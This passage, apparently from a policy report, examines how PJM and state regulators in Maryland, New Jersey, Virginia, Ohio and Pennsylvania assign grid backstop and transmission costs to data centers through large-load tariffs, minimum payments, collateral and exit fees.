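The Maryland complaint, still pending on July 27, raises the larger question of who pays for regional lines. That day, PJM urged FERC to rule promptly so that the dispute would not delay lines the grid needs. PJM argues that granting the complaint would require FERC to reconsider its view that all customers benefit from a stronger high-voltage grid. It also notes that states can already make data centers pay more of the costs that reach their zones. That works for a state with its own data centers, but Maryland's regulators cannot charge a data center in Virginia.

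## State laws and tariffs that decide which customers pay

PJM can bill a zone or a supplier, but a state commission decides how a utility divides its regulated charges among households, shops and data centers. Utilities in neighboring states can therefore receive similar bills from PJM but charge households very different amounts. New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 that makes data centers pay a share of the backstop costs, but the detailed rules aren't due until 2027. The rules in Ohio and Pennsylvania mostly cover transmission and distribution costs.

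### What state regulators can and cannot set

The governors promised in January 2026 to use their powers to assign the cost of new capacity to data centers. In April, six of them and the mayor of Washington, D.C., instead asked PJM to charge new data centers directly, in a letter published by the Maryland Governor's Office. They made an exception for states like Virginia where the utility owns power plants and regulators already have a separate class for large customers.

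In a May letter, PJM's chief executive in turn reminded the governors of their promise and warned that other customers might have to pay if states did nothing (Mills, 2026). He added that unclear rules could lead to protests at FERC and delay the purchase. Something close to this happened in September, when FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about cost allocation, and PJM delayed the purchase.

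Where one utility supplies everyone, the state commission sets the price of both power and delivery, so it can put data centers in their own class and charge that class for new power plants. In a state with retail choice, a data center can buy power from a competitive supplier at a negotiated price. New Jersey law bars the commission from setting that price, according to Lahvis and colleagues, so the commission can't order a supplier to charge a data center more and households less.

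PJM's backstop plan could avoid this problem by letting the distribution utility assign each customer a share of the cost. If the utility assigns $2 million a year to a data center, PJM bills the data center's supplier for that amount. The supplier could try to spread the charge over its household customers, but those households could switch to a competitor that doesn't have the charge.

A state can shift costs to data centers only if there are data centers to charge. The Joint Consumer Advocates asked what a state could do about a bill to a supplier that serves none. The PJM Legislators Collaborative (2026), a group of state lawmakers, warned that forecast errors and defaults would leave suppliers with large costs and "the general public as the payer of last resort". It wanted PJM to buy only for utilities and data centers that volunteered to take the risk. Some of a state's customers will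 have to cover such a loss, though the state can choose which ones.

Regulators also need to know how much of PJM's bill comes from each data center. In *Positioning States for Success in Retail Cost Allocation* (2026), a group of industrial customers (PJM ICC), Pennsylvania's consumer advocate (PA OCA) and the Citizens Utility Board (IL CUB) asked PJM to list backstop costs separately on suppliers' bills, broken down by data center. The bills would also show credits for data centers that bring capacity or accept curtailment. PJM's new registry of large loads could provide some of this information, but a state would still need the itemized bills to check what a supplier owes for each customer.

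### Minimum payments, collateral and exit fees

Most large-load tariffs combine several protections, because a utility can lose money on a data center in several ways.

| Tool | What it protects against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rate class | Mixing data centers' costs with those of other businesses | Costs that regulators don't assign to the class |
| Long contract | A customer that leaves soon after the utility builds | Equipment that outlasts the contract |
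| Minimum payment | A customer that uses less than it requested | The share above the minimum |
| Collateral | Bankruptcy or refusal to pay | Losses larger than the collateral |
| Exit fee | Early departure | Costs larger than the fee |
| Upfront payment | Stranded equipment at or near the site | Regional lines and capacity |
| Direct assignment of backstop costs | Households paying for plants meant for data centers | Data centers that never open |

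Suppose a data center contracts for 100 MW and must pay for at least 85 percent of it, but uses only 40 MW. The utility bills it for 85 MW, and other customers may have to pay for the remaining 15 MW. At PJM's average transmission cost of about $93,000 per megawatt a year, the data center pays $7.9 million and leaves $1.4 million uncovered. Without a minimum, it would pay $3.7 million and leave $5.6 million uncovered.

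The details of AEP Ohio's tariff, the largest utility tariff of this kind in Ohio, can weaken or strengthen these protections. The contract formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets a minimum of about 60 percent of contracted capacity for a 25 MW data center, 72.5 percent for 50 MW and 82.5 percent for 100 MW. The percentage stops rising at 85 percent, which it reaches at about 117 MW. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) instead describes the minimum as at least 85 percent. A customer also owes at least 85 percent of its highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months, so a data center that has used its full 100 MW can't immediately reduce its billed demand below 85 MW.

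The new minimum still clearly protects other customers better than AEP Ohio's earlier tariff, which had a 65 percent minimum, according to the law firm Vorys. The earlier minimum would have left 35 MW uncovered in the 100 MW example.

An AEP Ohio customer can't pay the exit fee and leave its contract until five years after the ramp period, the first few years in which its contracted capacity rises in steps. Three years of the contract remain at that point, and the fee equals three years of minimum payments, so a company that leaves as early as it can saves nothing.

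AEP Ohio also requires collateral equal to half the minimum charges over the whole contract, because a customer that goes bankrupt may not pay them. At $7.9 million a year for 12 years, the collateral would be about $47 million, though lower minimums during the ramp period would reduce it. A company is exempt if it has a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. The exemption makes sense if the company signs the contract itself or guarantees it. The company's finances would offer much less protection if it rented space from a developer without guaranteeing the developer's contract.

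AEP Ohio also requires customers to agree to repay its construction costs if, before service begins, they cancel a project or delay it by more than 12 months. This obligation ends when the utility finishes the work, and the minimum payments then apply.

### How the states' terms compare

The table compares AEP Ohio's terms with Dominion's in Virginia, reported by WYDaily (2025) and the Thomas Jefferson Institute's *The SCC Decides*. The other terms come from the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), which became part of P.L. 2026, c. 32, and from K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026).

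| | AEP Ohio | Dominion, Virginia | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 25 MW | 25 MW | Commission sets it, at 50 MW or less | 50 MW alone, 100 MW combined |
| Contract length | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | 10 years, unless the commission changes it | Ramp of 3 to 5 years, plus at least 5 years |
| Minimum payment | About 60 to 85% | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | 85% of requested supply | At least 80% |
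| What it covers | Wires | Wires and generation | Wires, supply and backstop costs | Wires |
| Date | In effect since July 23, 2025 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Standards due by July 2027 | Guidance issued May 12, 2026 |

AEP Ohio's and New Jersey's rules apply only to data centers, while Virginia's and Pennsylvania's can also apply to factories and other large customers.

Virginia's lower minimum charge for generation leaves more of the generation cost uncovered. If a 100 MW customer uses only 40 MW, it pays for 60 MW of generation, and other customers may have to pay for the remaining 40 MW. A lower minimum is defensible because Dominion can sell spare capacity elsewhere in PJM, but it can't move a substation. Selling 40 MW of capacity would bring in about $4.7 million a year at $325 per MW-day, but only about $0.7 million at $50. The price is most likely to fall that far if many data centers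 cancel at once.

None of these contracts lasts as long as a typical power line. In the earlier example of $300 million of lines paid off over 40 years, the utility would still have $210 million to recover after AEP Ohio's 12 years and $195 million after Dominion's 14. AEP Ohio's contract continues after the first term unless either side gives three years' notice, so the utility would at least have time to look for another customer.

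Pennsylvania has the shortest minimum contract but handles this risk better for local upgrades. The customer pays upfront for any upgrade the utility wouldn't otherwise need, even if other customers benefit. The utility must also make the contract long enough to recover everything it spends on the customer. The exception is work already in an approved long-term improvement plan. But the commission left for later cases how to split the cost of partly shared upgrades, which are the ones companies and utilities are most likely to fight over.

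Thresholds caused a bigger dispute in Pennsylvania, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026). The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 MW for the larger utilities, while PPL and FirstEnergy preferred 200 MW. PPL argued that the risk of stranded costs is fundamentally different in states where the utility also has to build power plants. PPL is right that a utility that owns only wires can't be left with an unneeded power plant, but it could still be left with an unneeded substation built for a 150 MW data center, which a 200 MW threshold would exempt.

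The final rule can also miss two 40 MW data centers on nearby but separate sites, because each is below the 50 MW limit for one site and their 80 MW total is below the 100 MW limit for combined sites. PECO asked the commission to prevent this by using 50 MW for both limits. The commission kept the 100 MW limit but lets utilities apply the tariff to smaller customers.

Start dates and exemptions matter as much as the percentages. Virginia's commission issued its order in November 2025, but the contract terms apply to customers that sign and begin service from January 2027, so developers had more than a year to try to sign under the old terms. AEP Ohio exempts data centers that already had service or a contract, but a pending rate case could change that exemption.

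New Jersey's law gives existing projects a narrower exemption. A data center that a utility approved before the law took effect doesn't have to provide the 85 percent guarantee or the new collateral for that service, but it still has to pay its share of backstop costs. The commission can phase in that charge.

Under the final text of New Jersey's bill, a data center that brings new capacity has lower backstop costs and is protected from some curtailment, but the 85 percent guarantee still applies. Utility Dive reported that data centers could avoid the guarantee and other requirements by bringing capacity or being flexible. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed this, but the Senate removed the clause in May.

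Data centers in New Jersey can also pay other customers to use less power at the peak. For example, if a 100 MW data center paid for batteries and efficiency work that cut other customers' peak by 30 MW, it would owe backstop costs on only the remaining 70 MW. Reducing the peak this way could be much faster than building a power plant. But the law fixes the value of the reduction at the start, so somebody else has to cover the difference if the batteries later deliver less.

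Another law signed the same day requires state approval for the local transmission projects that PJM barely reviews. Governor Sherrill said these projects had cost $14.7 billion since 2008 and made up 79 percent of what customers paid for transmission. Unlike a data center tariff, state review could stop an unnecessary project before customers are charged for it.

### Whether tariffs deter speculation or move projects

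It is too early to measure the effects of most of these rules, because only AEP Ohio's tariff has been in force for more than a year. According to PUCO (2025), the state's utility commission, the parties in that case proposed two settlements. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition, Constellation and several business groups backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and advocates for households backed the other, which the commission adopted. The tariff set stricter terms for data centers, but the commission also ordered AEP Ohio to lift its moratorium on connecting new ones.

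The biggest recent fall in expected demand came in the autumn of 2026, when utilities across PJM cut their large-load forecasts, as Howland reported. State tariffs may have contributed, but the timing gives little support for that, because Virginia's and New Jersey's terms weren't in effect yet and Pennsylvania's were only guidance. PJM had also tightened its own rules for counting large loads.

A drop in requests at one utility right after a tariff takes effect can overstate the drop in real demand. Suppose a developer asks three utilities to serve the same 500 MW data center. The requests total 1,500 MW. If the developer withdraws its request to the utility with the strictest terms, the total falls by 500 MW, even though the developer still plans to build the data center.

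These tariffs will probably remove more speculative projects than real ones. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimates that a 100 MW data center costs about $3 billion. Collateral of $47 million is 1.6 percent of that, and a large technology company may not have to provide any. But a developer with no tenant and only an option on land would struggle to raise $47 million. A minimum payment also adds nothing to the bill of a data center that uses most of the power it requested.

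Upfront payments are more likely to move a real project to another state, because a company has to pay them even if it uses all its power. If connecting a 200 MW data center costs $100 million, the company could avoid paying that upfront by choosing a state that spreads the cost across all customers. But $100 million is less than 2 percent of the data center's total cost, and many companies would probably pay it to connect a year earlier.

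Regulators would need to follow individual projects across state lines to tell the two apart. New Jersey's law will help, because it requires data center companies to disclose similar requests they have made to other utilities, including those in other states. The tariff has mainly moved projects if most of the withdrawn ones reappear elsewhere, and has mainly removed speculation if they disappear and never had a tenant or financing.

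If a data center moves from Ohio to Indiana but stays in PJM, AEP Ohio's customers avoid the risk of paying for its local lines, but it still affects the regional capacity price. This is a good argument for states to coordinate, as the energy think tank RMI recommends in *What PJM States Can Do to Ensure Affordable, Reliable Electricity* (2026). If a speculative project disappears instead of moving, that can help everyone, because PJM no longer tries to buy capacity for it.

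### Which states can charge data centers for the backstop

New Jersey law explicitly requires the commission to make a data center pay its proportionate share of a utility's backstop costs if the utility included that data center in the large loads it reported to PJM. The law also lets the commission recover stranded costs from large data centers as a class when deposits and other security don't cover those costs. If one data center fails, the others could therefore have to pay before households do.

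The schedule is tight. The commission has until July 2027 to set its standards, and utilities then have up to 180 days to propose tariffs, so some proposals may not arrive until January 2028. PJM plans to choose the backstop plants in May 2027, and the first could start earning contract payments in June 2028. If New Jersey has no rule in place by then, PJM will allocate the charges based on peak demand, and households will pay part of them.

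New Jersey may also be able to avoid some of the purchase. Lahvis and colleagues think its utilities might qualify to opt out through the new program for reducing peak demand, because PJM's plan exempts areas that meet their needs that way.

Virginia has a separate class for large customers and the authority to divide costs between classes, but it hasn't finished doing so. Its commission told Dominion to propose a way to assign generation costs in its 2027 rate case, according to Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). The 60 percent minimum ensures that a large customer pays for much of the generation it requests, but it doesn't determine what share of a backstop contract data centers should pay.

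Other states where utilities own power plants, such as West Virginia and Kentucky, also set the price of generation. Their commissions could assign backstop costs through an ordinary rate case, provided they act before the charges begin.

Ohio and Pennsylvania are less prepared because neither AEP Ohio's tariff nor Pennsylvania's model tariff sets a rule for backstop costs, though both protect other customers from paying for unused wires. Both states would need to tell their distribution utilities how to assign those costs. The tariffs could make that easier because they already identify large customers and require them to sign long contracts, but Pennsylvania would first have to turn its guidance into binding terms for each utility.

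It is less clear how Maryland and Illinois would assign these costs. Both signed the April letter asking PJM to charge data centers directly. Commonwealth Edison, the largest utility in Illinois, has individual agreements that protect against the cost of unused wires, but they don't determine who pays for new power plants. Maryland's consumer advocate told FERC that households could have to pay if states fail to shift the cost to data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. The office also objected to 15-year contracts, noting that PJM had said five-year private contracts could help with the shortage. Shorter contracts would leave states with less cost to divide if data centers never arrived, but would make new plants harder to finance.

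Even New Jersey's law doesn't compensate households for the higher price in the regular capacity auction. The original bill would have protected other customers from increases in capacity and energy rates caused by data centers. An Assembly committee narrowed that protection to transmission and distribution costs in February 2026, five months before the bill became law.
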